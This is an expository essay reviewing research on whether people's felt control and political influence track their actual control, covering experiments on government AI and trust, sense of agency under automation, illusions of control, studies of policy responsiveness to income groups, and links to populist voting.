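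Using AI in government can be seen as delegation, in which citizens and officials hand a task to an agent they can't fully supervise. Three problems may follow. People may be unable to understand how the system reaches its decisions (assessability). The state may lose the staff and skills it would need to do the work without AI (dependency). People may also have no effective way to challenge a decision (contestability).

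The researchers recruited 1,201 people from Prolific, an online panel of volunteers, and matched the sample to the British population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and risk assessment in bail decisions. For each text, the researchers randomly assigned participants one of five versions. One version described officials doing the work, and another described AI doing it and emphasized the advantages of using AI. The other three mentioned the same advantages but added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability.

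After each text, participants answered two questions about trust in government and two about loss of control. One control statement was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The other was that decisions affecting the respondent's life "are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table shows the average answers of the 1,198 people in the analysis. Higher numbers mean more trust or a stronger feeling of lost control, on a scale from 1 to 7.

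| Version of the text | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, plus dependency | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, plus contestability | Lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, plus assessability | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |

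When people read only about the benefits of AI, they trusted the government more but felt less in control. This is a good reason not to substitute polls about confidence in regulators for questions about having a say.

All three warnings raised the feeling of lost control much more than the text about benefits alone did, by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations against 0.25, compared with the text about officials. With the dependency warning, the share of answers above the middle of the scale rose from 45.4 percent to 81.6 percent. Wuttke and colleagues also give 45.4 percent as the share of people who wanted more AI in government after reading the text about officials, so one of these figures may be a mistake. After reading a warning, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

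Wuttke and colleagues describe how AI in government could lead to "failure by success", in which efficient services first win support, then cost the government trust as people learn about the risks. Their experiment shows that warnings about these risks have an effect, but it does not show that public opinion will develop in this order. Participants answered immediately after reading, so the effect may fade. In real life, they would also hear more positive accounts from ministers and companies.

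The experiment can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI, because it lacks two comparisons. No version described officials providing a faster service, so the rise in trust may come from the promise of better service rather than from AI. No version warned about the faults of human administration either. People might also feel a loss of control after reading that the tax office depends on one contractor, or that nobody can get through to the appeals department.

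Some participants probably answered about the country in the text rather than the country they live in. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who had read about dependency agreed much more strongly that the British government could no longer function effectively without AI. Reading the text could not have changed how much the government actually depends on AI, so the results are better evidence of how people would feel under a government that depended on AI than of how they feel now.

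Nobody's actual influence changed during the experiment, which took about six and a half minutes. News reports about automated benefit decisions could probably shift the answers too, even if the benefits office had used the software for years.

The answers in the officials version also show how much general discontent such questions pick up. Those participants had just read about people doing the work, and the control statements don't mention AI, yet their average answer was already slightly above the middle of the scale. A survey that asks only about control over AI will probably pick up some of the same discontent. Researchers could check this by including the old statement about having no say in government. If answers to the two items always rose and fell together, the AI question would add little.

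### Consultation and felt influence

Governments could try to give people more say over AI through consultations or citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations. It is unclear whether taking part makes people feel more influential. Wuttke and colleagues tested warnings but no remedies, so their experiment can't show whether a right of appeal or a promise to consult the public would restore the sense of control. The British call-centre workers felt less negative about software when they could challenge their scores, which is some evidence that such measures might help. But those workers could correct decisions about themselves, which is a more direct form of influence than advising a ministry.

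To find out whether taking part in an assembly on AI changes people's sense of political efficacy, a study could draw the members by lot from a larger group of willing people and put the same questions to those who weren't drawn. Interviewing only the members, before and after, wouldn't be enough. People who accept an invitation to spend several weekends discussing AI are probably more confident about politics than those who decline, and their confidence may change over the same months for other reasons. The study should ask about internal and external efficacy separately, because members might learn a lot about AI and still conclude that the government ignores them.

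The timing of the last interview also matters, because members may feel influential on the final day and much less so a year later if nothing has come of their work. To tell whether an assembly gave people influence or only made them feel heard, researchers would have to record which recommendations the government adopted and whether it had already planned to adopt them. Even a large effect on a hundred members wouldn't show up in a national survey unless people who didn't take part also came to believe that the assembly spoke for them.

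## Feeling in control while a machine does the work

Surveys can't show whether people are right about how much control they have over AI, because nobody knows how much say a respondent has over, for example, her hospital's software. In a laboratory, experimenters decide how much control each participant has. They can let participants steer, let a machine steer, or provide a slider that does nothing, and then ask participants how much control they felt. Many of these experiments concern the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something.

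### How the feeling arises

According to the comparator account, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If someone moves a mouse to the left and the pointer goes left, the prediction matches the result and she feels that she moved the pointer. If the pointer drifts to the right, she feels that something else is interfering.

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in 1999 that people infer afterwards whether they caused an event. They conclude that they did if they thought of it just before it happened, the thought fits the event and they see no other likely cause. In one experiment, a participant and the researchers' accomplice together moved a pointer over pictures of small objects. The participant heard the name of an object through headphones, and the accomplice made the pointer stop on that object. Participants were more inclined to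 feel that they had intended the stop when they heard the word a few seconds before it than when they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

Both accounts may be partly right, but they have different implications for AI. Suppose a tenant asks a language model for a firm but polite letter to her landlord. She can't predict the wording, so on the comparator account she should have little sense of having written it. On Wegner and Wheatley's account, her feeling also depends on how visible the model is. The letter fits what she had in mind, but the model is an obvious alternative cause. If the model quietly finished her sentences as she typed, she might credit herself with more of the letter. People could then feel in control of work a machine mostly did, as long as they didn't notice its part.

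### Ratings and the timing of a tone

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how strongly they felt they caused something. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that such explicit reports may be susceptible to demand characteristics, so people may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

Intentional binding, the tendency for a voluntary action and its effect to seem closer together in time, offers a way to measure the sense of control without asking about it. *Beyond the “urge to move”* describes a version in which participants watch a clock and report when they pressed a button or heard a tone. In some trials the press or the tone occurs alone, and in others the press causes the tone. When the press causes the tone, people tend to place the press later and the tone earlier than when each occurs alone. If, to use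 invented numbers, the press seems 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, a real gap of 250 milliseconds seems like 190, and the binding is 60 milliseconds. In an early experiment, the gap seemed longer instead of shorter when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the participant move.

Critics object that binding may reflect perceived causation rather than agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research in which binding occurred whenever cause and effect were linked, even when agency and intention were held constant. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* notes that binding also occurs when people merely watch an action. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, the earlier studies of involuntary movements had methodological flaws, and intention makes little difference to binding. If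 the critics are right, someone could show strong binding while watching a machine she doesn't control, because she sees that it causes the result.

*Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests that binding might still contribute to the sense of agency by making people more aware of how closely an effect follows their action. But the objection is strong enough that researchers shouldn't measure binding instead of asking people whether they feel in control.

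### An autopilot with four settings

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used ratings and time estimates to study automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared on their path, the software alerted them, and their aircraft needed a new heading. The software did a different amount of this work in each of four settings.

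| Setting | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Software | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Software | Software | Person |
| Full automation | Software | Software | Software |

A message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later, and participants estimated the delay. After nine trials with each setting, they also rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

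With each step towards full automation, the delays seemed longer to participants and their ratings fell, both signs of a weaker sense of agency. In three of the settings, participants pressed the same button at the end, yet they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre when the software had chosen the heading. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as does the match between intention and result.

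The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within each person. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each person contributed only four pairs of values, one per setting, and anything that changes steadily with automation, including boredom, could correlate strongly with the ratings. Under full automation, participants also timed the delay from a green light rather than from their own button press, and automation did not significantly change the estimates at the shortest delay. The ratings are easier to interpret, and they followed how much control people actually had.

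Feeling in control may affect safety. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed the loss of this feeling as one reason operators struggle to take over when automated equipment fails.

### Lottery tickets and broken sliders

Berberian's participants could see what the software was doing, but people may misjudge their control more easily when they can't see how an outcome comes about. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds warrant. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets that showed football players. Clark and Wohl (2021) report that 27 of them chose their ticket and 26 received one from the experimenter. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked them how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their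 ticket wanted more than $8 on average, and the others about $2. With 53 tickets and a prize of $53, each ticket was worth $1 on average.

A high asking price doesn't prove that people thought the ticket they chose was more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that people may have liked the player on their ticket, or expected to regret selling a winner they had picked. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, they found little sign that choice creates an illusion of control. In one lottery, people who chose three numbers from 1 to 6 rated their chances at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people who received random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of a 50-cent bonus.

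Klusowski and colleagues attributed the differences that did appear to beliefs people already held. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people think the middle one of three tickets is the luckiest. If everyone can choose, all 30 end up with a ticket they think is lucky. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of them do. The choosers are more confident on average, even though choosing didn't change anyone's mind.

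*The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, also describes four earlier experiments that failed to replicate Langer's findings and those of a related study. Her lottery study is therefore weak evidence that a meaningless choice makes people feel in control. Klusowski and colleagues did find that people felt more likely to get what they wanted when choosing improved their chances.

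Social media users often can't tell what difference their control settings make. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a news feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a setting did something unexpected, users often blamed themselves.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, found a much smaller effect than the original, which they put at about one point on a seven-point scale. They showed a Twitter feed for one minute to 762 Americans drawn from a probability sample. Participants had either no setting, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a slider that only shuffled them, or a button that swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points. The 2018 effect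 may have been larger because that experiment showed ten posts at a time, so even a broken slider was useful for bringing up new ones.

Only 28 percent of the people with the broken slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimated that using it raised the probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 percent. Settings that don't work may therefore create a false sense of control, but this experiment suggests the effect is small.

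The same study shows how much the wording of a question about control matters. Participants rated their agreement with "I felt in control" and "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". After Hsu and colleagues reversed the scores for the second statement, the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.36. In follow-up experiments with Twitter users, people who had a slider but didn't touch it also felt more in control, but they weren't more satisfied. They may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while those who used the slider may have meant that they had. Pew's question about control over AI in daily life can be read in the same two ways.

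### When a little control is enough

People can also have real control over one part of a process and pay too little attention to the rest. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) invited 132 students to answer questions for a profile on a new campus website. They told some students that the site would publish their profile and others that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The first group answered 80.8 percent of the intrusive questions. The second group answered 61.5 percent, although its risk of exposure was half as large.

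Brandimarte and colleagues think the random selection made students feel less in control. The selection also halved the benefit of having a profile, but the second group wrote no less in answer to open questions, which suggests they hadn't simply lost interest.

In another of their experiments, 134 people answered ten questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Other groups had to tick a box to allow publication, either one box for all their answers or one for each question. The first group could still prevent publication by leaving questions blank. Compared with that group, people with a single box allowed the researchers to publish about 25 percentage points more of their answers, and people with a box for each question allowed about 36 points more. Everyone with a single box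 ticked it. A further group could also allow publication of their gender, age and country of birth, which make people easier to identify, and all of them did.

These people were right to think they controlled what the researchers published, but they had no control over what readers would do with the information. The boxes may have distracted them from that risk. If a survey had asked whether they felt in control of their answers, they would have truthfully said yes, and the survey would not have detected the problem. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge, however, that there is no objective standard for judging whether participants revealed too much.

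A little control can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, but knew its forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using all the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20.

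Across the experiments, people were considerably more likely to use the model if they could change its forecasts, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. The size of the change they could make mattered surprisingly little. In one experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think that the model was better than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't necessarily want more of it.

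In this case, a little control helped because the model was better than most people's judgement. An employer could use the same approach to make staff accept a bad model. And if people care mainly about having some control, their answers may change little as they lose the power to correct a program, until they have almost none left. The experiments don't test this directly, since they compared people with different amounts of control rather than people who were losing it.

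### Approving what the AI has written

Generative AI makes it easy to leave people with only the final approval. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of dividing a 1,000-word creative writing task between a person and an AI. In one, the AI came up with the ideas and outlined, drafted and edited the text, while the person mainly accepted or rejected the results, much like the autopilot setting in which the person only presses the button.

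Writers took about the same time with all three designs, but this one had the clearest disadvantages. Its writers were less satisfied, and their texts were lower in quality and less varied as a group. This suggests that people don't always enjoy handing over most of a task, even if chatbot users sometimes approve of exchanges that put their judgement at risk. It doesn't show that these writers felt like bystanders, because satisfaction isn't the same as felt control.

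Users can also prefer a design other than the one that makes them feel most in control. *Am I in Control* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested changes to the TikTok feed. When users had to start each video themselves instead of it playing automatically, they felt more agency and their sense of time was less distorted. But they most liked a version that divided the feed into pages, whose measured effects were subtler. A company that chose the most popular design might not choose the one that makes users feel most in control. The play button also lets users decide only when a video starts, while TikTok still decides which videos to offer them.

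What people believe about an AI can affect their experience even if the AI doesn't exist. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which participants felt more immersed in a game, or thought they had performed better, because they believed that an AI was adapting the task to them. Studies of AI tools should therefore compare a working tool with both a sham tool and no tool, to separate the AI's effects from those of expecting its help.

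A single question about control is especially uninformative when an AI carries out a long task. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a new payment page, and the agent edits 40 files and runs its own tests. She chose the goal and approved the result, so she might say she was in control. But she may not know how the page works or be able to repair it without the agent. Researchers would do better to ask separately who chose the goal, who chose the method, whether she understands the result and whether she could undo it. They could also plant a change she hadn't requested and see whether she notices it before she approves the code. If she feels in control but misses the change, her answer overstates her control.

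### From one person's tool to a whole society

People can judge their control over a tool best when they see the result quickly, know what the machine did and can check whether a different action would have changed the result. A driver who is unsure whether she or the lane assistant is steering can find out by turning the wheel slightly. The users of the broken slider could have compared the number of likes on the posts, but they had only a minute to browse the feed. The students who filled in profiles would probably never learn who had read them.

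Usually, none of these conditions hold when people try to influence society. A voter can't rerun an election to see what would have happened if she had voted differently, and a law may take years to have visible effects. She therefore relies much more on news, conversations and general expectations to answer a survey question about political influence than a pilot does to answer one about an autopilot. Most experiments also last minutes or hours, which is too short for people to get used to having less control.

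Individual control is the wrong standard for politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. A citizen who feels that her ballot had no effect on the result is usually correct, even in a democracy that responds well to its voters. It matters more whether the government acts differently when many people want something else.

People can also keep full control of their own tools while collectively losing influence. Suppose everyone who applies for a job uses AI to write the application. Each applicant chooses what to emphasise, rewrites a few sentences and truthfully reports feeling in control. The employer can no longer tell the applications apart, so it buys a program that ranks people by their past salaries. The applicants could still give the writing tool the highest ratings, even though what they write no longer affects who gets the job.

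## Whether felt political influence tracks actual influence on policy

The closest available measure of a group's actual influence is policy responsiveness, the degree to which government decisions change with what the public, or a part of it, wants. Researchers study it by comparing many proposed policies and checking whether governments adopt the ones that more people want. If felt influence follows actual influence, groups whose wishes affect policy less should report having less say. This is hard to test because researchers still disagree about how much influence ordinary citizens have.

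### Estimating who influences policy

The simplest model of responsiveness treats each proposed policy as one observation:

chance of adoption = α + β × public support + error.

The slope β measures responsiveness. If β is zero, a policy that 80 percent of people want is no more likely to pass than one that 20 percent want. The constant α measures how readily the government adopts policies regardless of public opinion.

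To compare two groups' influence, researchers put both groups' support into the same equation. Suppose 60 percent of affluent people favour each of two policies, while 40 percent of middle-income people favour one and 70 percent favour the other. If governments adopt policies of both kinds equally often, middle-income support makes no difference to adoption when affluent support is the same.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, applied this method to 1,779 policy changes that American pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support at the 50th income percentile ("average citizens") and at the 90th ("economic elites"), counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

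| Predictor of adoption | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Support among average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Support among the affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Alignment of interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page's model predicts that, with interest groups evenly split and average citizens neutral, a policy has about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favour it, and a 45 percent chance if four in five do. The same change in support among average citizens leaves the predicted chance near 30 percent. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

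All three predictors together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether a policy is adopted. The data also cover only proposals that were included in polls. If a group can keep an idea from being discussed, the method will mostly miss that influence.

### How firm the near-zero result is

The "economic elites" in these data are people at the 90th income percentile, who are not especially rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, notes that a family of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could reach that level. He thinks the super-rich probably have undue influence, but these data can't show it. Gilens and Page used the affluent as a stand-in for the wealthy and expected the truly wealthy to have even more influence.

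Middle-income and affluent Americans also mostly want the same policies. Across policies, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for measurement error. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of 1,779 policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, which is not significantly different from an even split.

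That score is less reassuring than it looks. The government adopted 60 of the 185 disputed policies, or about 32 percent. If it had picked those 60 at random, the affluent would have won about

107 × 0.32 + 78 × 0.68 ≈ 87

disagreements, because they favoured 107 of the policies and opposed 78. The middle would have won the other 98, the reverse of the actual result. Most proposals fail, and the middle was more often on the side of leaving things as they were. Branham and colleagues report the same advantage in another form. The government adopted 37 percent of the disputed policies that the affluent favoured and 26 percent of those that the middle favoured. So the affluent seem to have had some extra influence, but they were a long way from always winning.

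Researchers also disputed whether the method can separate the influence of two groups that agree so often. One critic simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and found that the method missed it in more than 20 percent of trials. Gilens replied that the simulation had kept only about 5 percent of its datasets, those in which average citizens happened to look weak. Without this selection and a related error, the method missed their influence in less than 1 percent of trials. The reply addresses the simulation but doesn't settle whether the original model includes every relevant factor.

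#### A trend that vanishes when the data are pooled

Enns's criticism goes further. In earlier work, Gilens had handled the overlap by including only policies on which the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This left 723 policies for comparing the poor (the 10th income percentile) with the affluent, and estimated responsiveness was 0.02 to the poor and 0.46 to the affluent.

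Enns split these policies into those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more. Within each set, a policy was more likely to be adopted the more the poor supported it. The trend disappeared only when he combined the sets, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (affluent like it more) | 30% | 50% | 40% |
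| B (affluent like it more) | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C (poor like it more) | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D (poor like it more) | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The chance of adoption rises with support among the poor when policy A is compared with B, and when C is compared with D. It doesn't rise with their support across all four policies, because it averages 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of the poor are in favour.

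Enns added a term to the model indicating whether the affluent liked a policy more than the poor did. With that term, estimated responsiveness was 0.33 to the poor and 0.31 to the affluent. He also simulated a world in which both groups had equal influence but policies the affluent liked more had a separate advantage. Applied to the simulated data, Gilens's method gave estimates of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found.

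This doesn't prove that the poor have influence. In the invented example, the chance of adoption depends only on support among the affluent. Support among the poor still predicts adoption within each set because it rises and falls with affluent support. The real data don't fully fit that pattern either. At the same level of affluent support, a policy had about twice the odds of adoption if the affluent liked it clearly more than the poor did. If officials followed only the affluent, the opinions of the poor should make no difference when affluent support is the same.

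Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman disagree about what this extra advantage means. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, says it sounds close to Gilens's original claim. Enns replies that officials lack data on the gap between income groups and could hardly be acting on it, so something else must explain the advantage. Gelman's earlier research suggests one possibility. Differences between Republican and Democratic states follow the views of richer voters more closely than those of poorer voters, so politicians could match richer voters' views without listening to them in particular.

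Enns thinks Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds equally to different income groups, and he argues in the supplement to his article that correcting for measurement error doesn't help. He finds that policy responds to the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups. The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence is therefore now in doubt, though nobody has shown that they have as much as the affluent.

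#### Europe

European results depend on the method too. Studies that follow Gilens's approach, such as Schakel's (2021) on the Netherlands and Mathisen's (2022) on Norway, also find that policy responds much more to the affluent. Private donors matter far less in those countries than in the United States, so if the studies are right, campaign money can't be the whole explanation. But Enns argues that focusing on gaps in support can mislead in Europe as well. He cites other research, including Elkjær and Klitgaard's systematic review (2024), which finds that any inequality depends on the region, the party in power and the policy, and that policy is sometimes closest to what middle-income people, or even the poor, want.

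### Getting one's way without causing it

The American figures also show how easily people could misjudge their own influence. If officials had always obeyed affluent majorities and ignored everyone else, middle-income majorities would still have got the outcome they wanted on 89.6 percent of the policies. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". A middle-income voter who judged her influence by results could reasonably but wrongly conclude that officials had listened to her.

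People can also have influence without seeing it. A government that fears how pensioners will vote may drop a plan to cut pensions before announcing it. Pensioners then hear only about the cuts that go ahead.

| | High actual influence | Low actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt influence** | In 2024 Swiss voters approved an extra monthly pension payment that their government and parliament opposed. A pensioner who voted for it could rightly feel that people like her had a say. | In 2002 Chinese respondents reported more political say than Mexicans, although they couldn't vote their government out. |
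| **Low felt influence** | The pensioner whose government quietly drops cuts for fear of voters like her, but who hears only about the cuts that go ahead. | In 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms, and within days their government agreed to a new bailout with harsh conditions. A voter who felt powerless had good reason. |

A national average can't show how many people are in each cell. For simplicity, this example assumes 100 people who each either have influence or don't.

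| Survey | People with influence | Of these, feel they have it | People without influence | Of these, feel they have it | Average felt influence | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 80% |
| Second | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 50% |

Between the first and second surveys, people's beliefs become no more accurate than chance. By the third, 30 people have also lost their influence. The survey average stays at 50 percent, so an analyst who saw only that figure would report no change.

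### Whether people with less influence feel it

Researchers rarely know how much influence each respondent has, so they compare groups. Rennwald and Pontusson (2022) found in *Class Gaps in Perceptions of Political Voice* that working-class people in rich democracies tend to think they have less political voice than people in higher classes do. This gap is what one would expect if policy responds less to people with lower incomes. But people with less money and education may also be less confident for other reasons, so the gap alone doesn't show that they have noticed how policy responds.

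The differences in felt influence are also modest. In Pew Research Center's 2015 survey, the most and least educated Americans differed by 19 percentage points on whether voting gives people like them some say. For two groups of equal size, that gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so even if education measured actual influence perfectly, it would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers.

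Part of the weakness in the link between felt and actual influence may come from the survey questions. Esaiasson, Kölln and Turper (2015) argue in *External Efficacy and Perceived Responsiveness* that the two concepts are similar but distinct. A person can believe that officials don't care what she thinks and also that they give in whenever enough people complain. The standard efficacy item measures her view of officials' attitudes, while perceived responsiveness is her view of what they do. A survey could measure perceived responsiveness by asking how often the government changes its plans because of public opinion.

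Imprecise measurement weakens correlations by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the measures of felt and actual influence each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as 0.2. So the link may be stronger than the published gaps suggest, but a correlation of 0.4 would still leave many people mistaken about their influence. Correcting for random error also doesn't help if a question measures the wrong thing, which is Esaiasson and his colleagues' complaint.

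#### Countries and decades

Comparisons between countries suggest that people notice whether the government agrees with them personally more than whether it agrees with the public. *Ideological Congruence and Citizen Satisfaction* (Mayne and Hakhverdian 2017) used surveys from 25 democracies and found that citizens whose own views were close to the government's tended to be more satisfied with democracy. How well the government's position matched the views of citizens as a whole seemed to matter much less. Satisfaction isn't felt influence, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people's answers reflect how responsive their system is. For example, a voter with unusual opinions may feel ignored because her government does what most other citizens want.

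No comparable test exists for the long American decline in external efficacy. Gilens and Page's policy questions end in 2002, and slightly more than half of the decline came after 2000. To find out whether Americans became more pessimistic because policy became less responsive, researchers would have to extend the policy data by more than twenty years and agree on how to analyse them.

### Elections, ballots and potholes

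People's sense of influence does react to events, and some of these events change their actual influence.

Direct democracy lets citizens vote on laws themselves, a power they otherwise lack. *Democracy, Institutions and Attitudes about Citizen Influence on Government* (Bowler and Donovan, 2002) compared American states in 1992 and found higher internal and external efficacy where citizens voted on more ballot initiatives. The effect was comparable in size to that of formal education. But *Direct Democracy and Political Efficacy Reconsidered* (Dyck and Lascher, 2009) found no such benefit. The effect of initiatives is hard to isolate because the states that use them often, mostly in the West, differ from the others in many ways. The disagreement is a reason not to expect new voting rights alone to raise efficacy much.

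The clearest evidence that people learn from results comes from requests for local repairs. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation* (Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, 2017) studied almost 400,000 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website where people tell their council about potholes and broken street lights. People whose first problem got fixed were 57 percent more likely to submit a second report. The study recorded what people did rather than what they felt, and councils didn't choose at random which problems to fix. The pattern still makes sense, because someone who reports a pothole can go and look at it a month later, while people can almost never check their influence on national politics this way.

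Elections also give voters feedback, but mostly about who won. In *National Elections and Political Attitudes*, Clarke and Acock (1989) linked voting for winning candidates in the 1984 American elections to higher external efficacy. Researchers call the difference between people who voted for winners and people who voted for losers the winner-loser gap. It was 13 points on the OECD's question about having a say.

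Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in influence, but each winning vote counted for no more than each losing vote. In a district that splits 51 to 49, a voter on either side came equally close to deciding the result, and rain in one suburb might have reversed it. The winners have learned that they will get more of what they want, but not that their wishes make a difference.

The size of the gap also depends on the political system. Anderson and Guillory (1997), in *Political Institutions and Satisfaction with Democracy*, compared 11 European countries and found that losers were more satisfied where parties had to share power. Losers usually keep more actual influence there, for example through a junior coalition partner or a strong committee in parliament. This is some evidence that people notice real differences in influence, though this study also measured satisfaction rather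 than felt influence.

### Other reasons to feel heard or ignored

Education can raise how much political influence people feel they have without any change in policy, because it makes them more comfortable with politics and with survey questions about it. But it also gives them some real advantages, such as knowing which official to write to, so researchers can't treat its whole effect as measurement error and remove it.

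News coverage also matters, including coverage of the research itself. Enns counts 26 *New York Times* articles since 2012 that refer to Gilens and Page's work. Someone who reads in a headline that politicians listen only to the rich may become less confident in her own influence, even though it hasn't changed. Enns worries that such mistaken claims could keep people from taking part in politics. If enough middle-income voters stayed home because they thought nobody listened, politicians would have less reason to listen to them, and the belief would become partly true.

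Fair procedures may also make people feel influential. A council that holds a hearing and explains its decision might make residents feel heard even if it builds the road anyway. But in a series of experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) found that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they liked the outcome than on how officials had made it. Accepting a decision is different from feeling influential, and a person might feel heard and still refuse to accept the road. Still, the result suggests that people who are unhappy with outcomes won't easily give the government credit for listening.

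To judge whether a government follows public opinion, people need some idea of what the public wants. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, a bias called the false consensus effect. Suppose 40 percent of people in a country want to leave a trade agreement, but they believe 60 percent do. If the government stays in, they will sincerely tell a survey that it ignores the majority, even though it is doing what most people want.

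### How good a guide the feeling is

The evidence supports a weak link between felt and actual political influence. People with less education or from lower classes, who probably have less influence, tend to report less, and people seem to learn from results they can check themselves. The link is weakest for national policy, where most people see only whether they got what they wanted, and it should be least reliable just after a change of government.

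People misjudge their political influence in both directions. Supporters of the governing party probably overestimate theirs, and so do people who expect very little from their government. Opposition supporters probably underestimate theirs. Americans as a whole may now be too pessimistic, if Enns is right that policy still responds to the public. They also have a real grievance that has little to do with income. In Gilens and Page's data, even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. Someone who repeatedly watches popular proposals fail may conclude that people like her have no say, when the main obstacle is a political system that makes any change difficult.

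When surveys are used to detect a future loss of influence, the most worrying error is that people may still feel influential after they have lost influence. People are likely to notice if they start losing on issues they care about, but much less likely to notice if officials stop needing their support and, for now, keep doing what they want.

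## Felt powerlessness and populist voting

People who feel that the government ignores them can say so in a survey or vote for a party that promises to give them back control. If many vote this way, the vote share of populist parties could be another sign that people are losing influence. By the political scientist Cas Mudde's widely used definition, populism divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should carry out the people's general will.

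Explaining populist voting by felt powerlessness requires several steps. Suppose a car factory replaces its welders with robots. A welder loses his job, or fears that he will. He comes to feel that people like him have no say, blames politicians rather than bad luck or himself, and finds a populist party that blames them too. Any of these steps might not happen. He might retrain, feel powerless without blaming anyone, or live in a country where no such party stands for election. Most studies measure only some of these steps and assume the others.

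### Why powerless people might stay at home

People who feel powerless may not vote at all. William Gamson argued in *Power and Discontent* (1968) that people are most likely to mobilise when they distrust the government but think they can influence it, and that those who distrust it and feel unable to influence it tend to withdraw.

Tests of this hypothesis have had mixed results. *Putting out Fire with Gasoline* (2013) supports it. Among people with high self-efficacy, those with low trust were more likely to protest, while those with high trust preferred more conventional political activities. For populist voting, the hypothesis suggests that the typical supporter should feel ignored by the government (low external efficacy) but confident in her own abilities (high internal efficacy).

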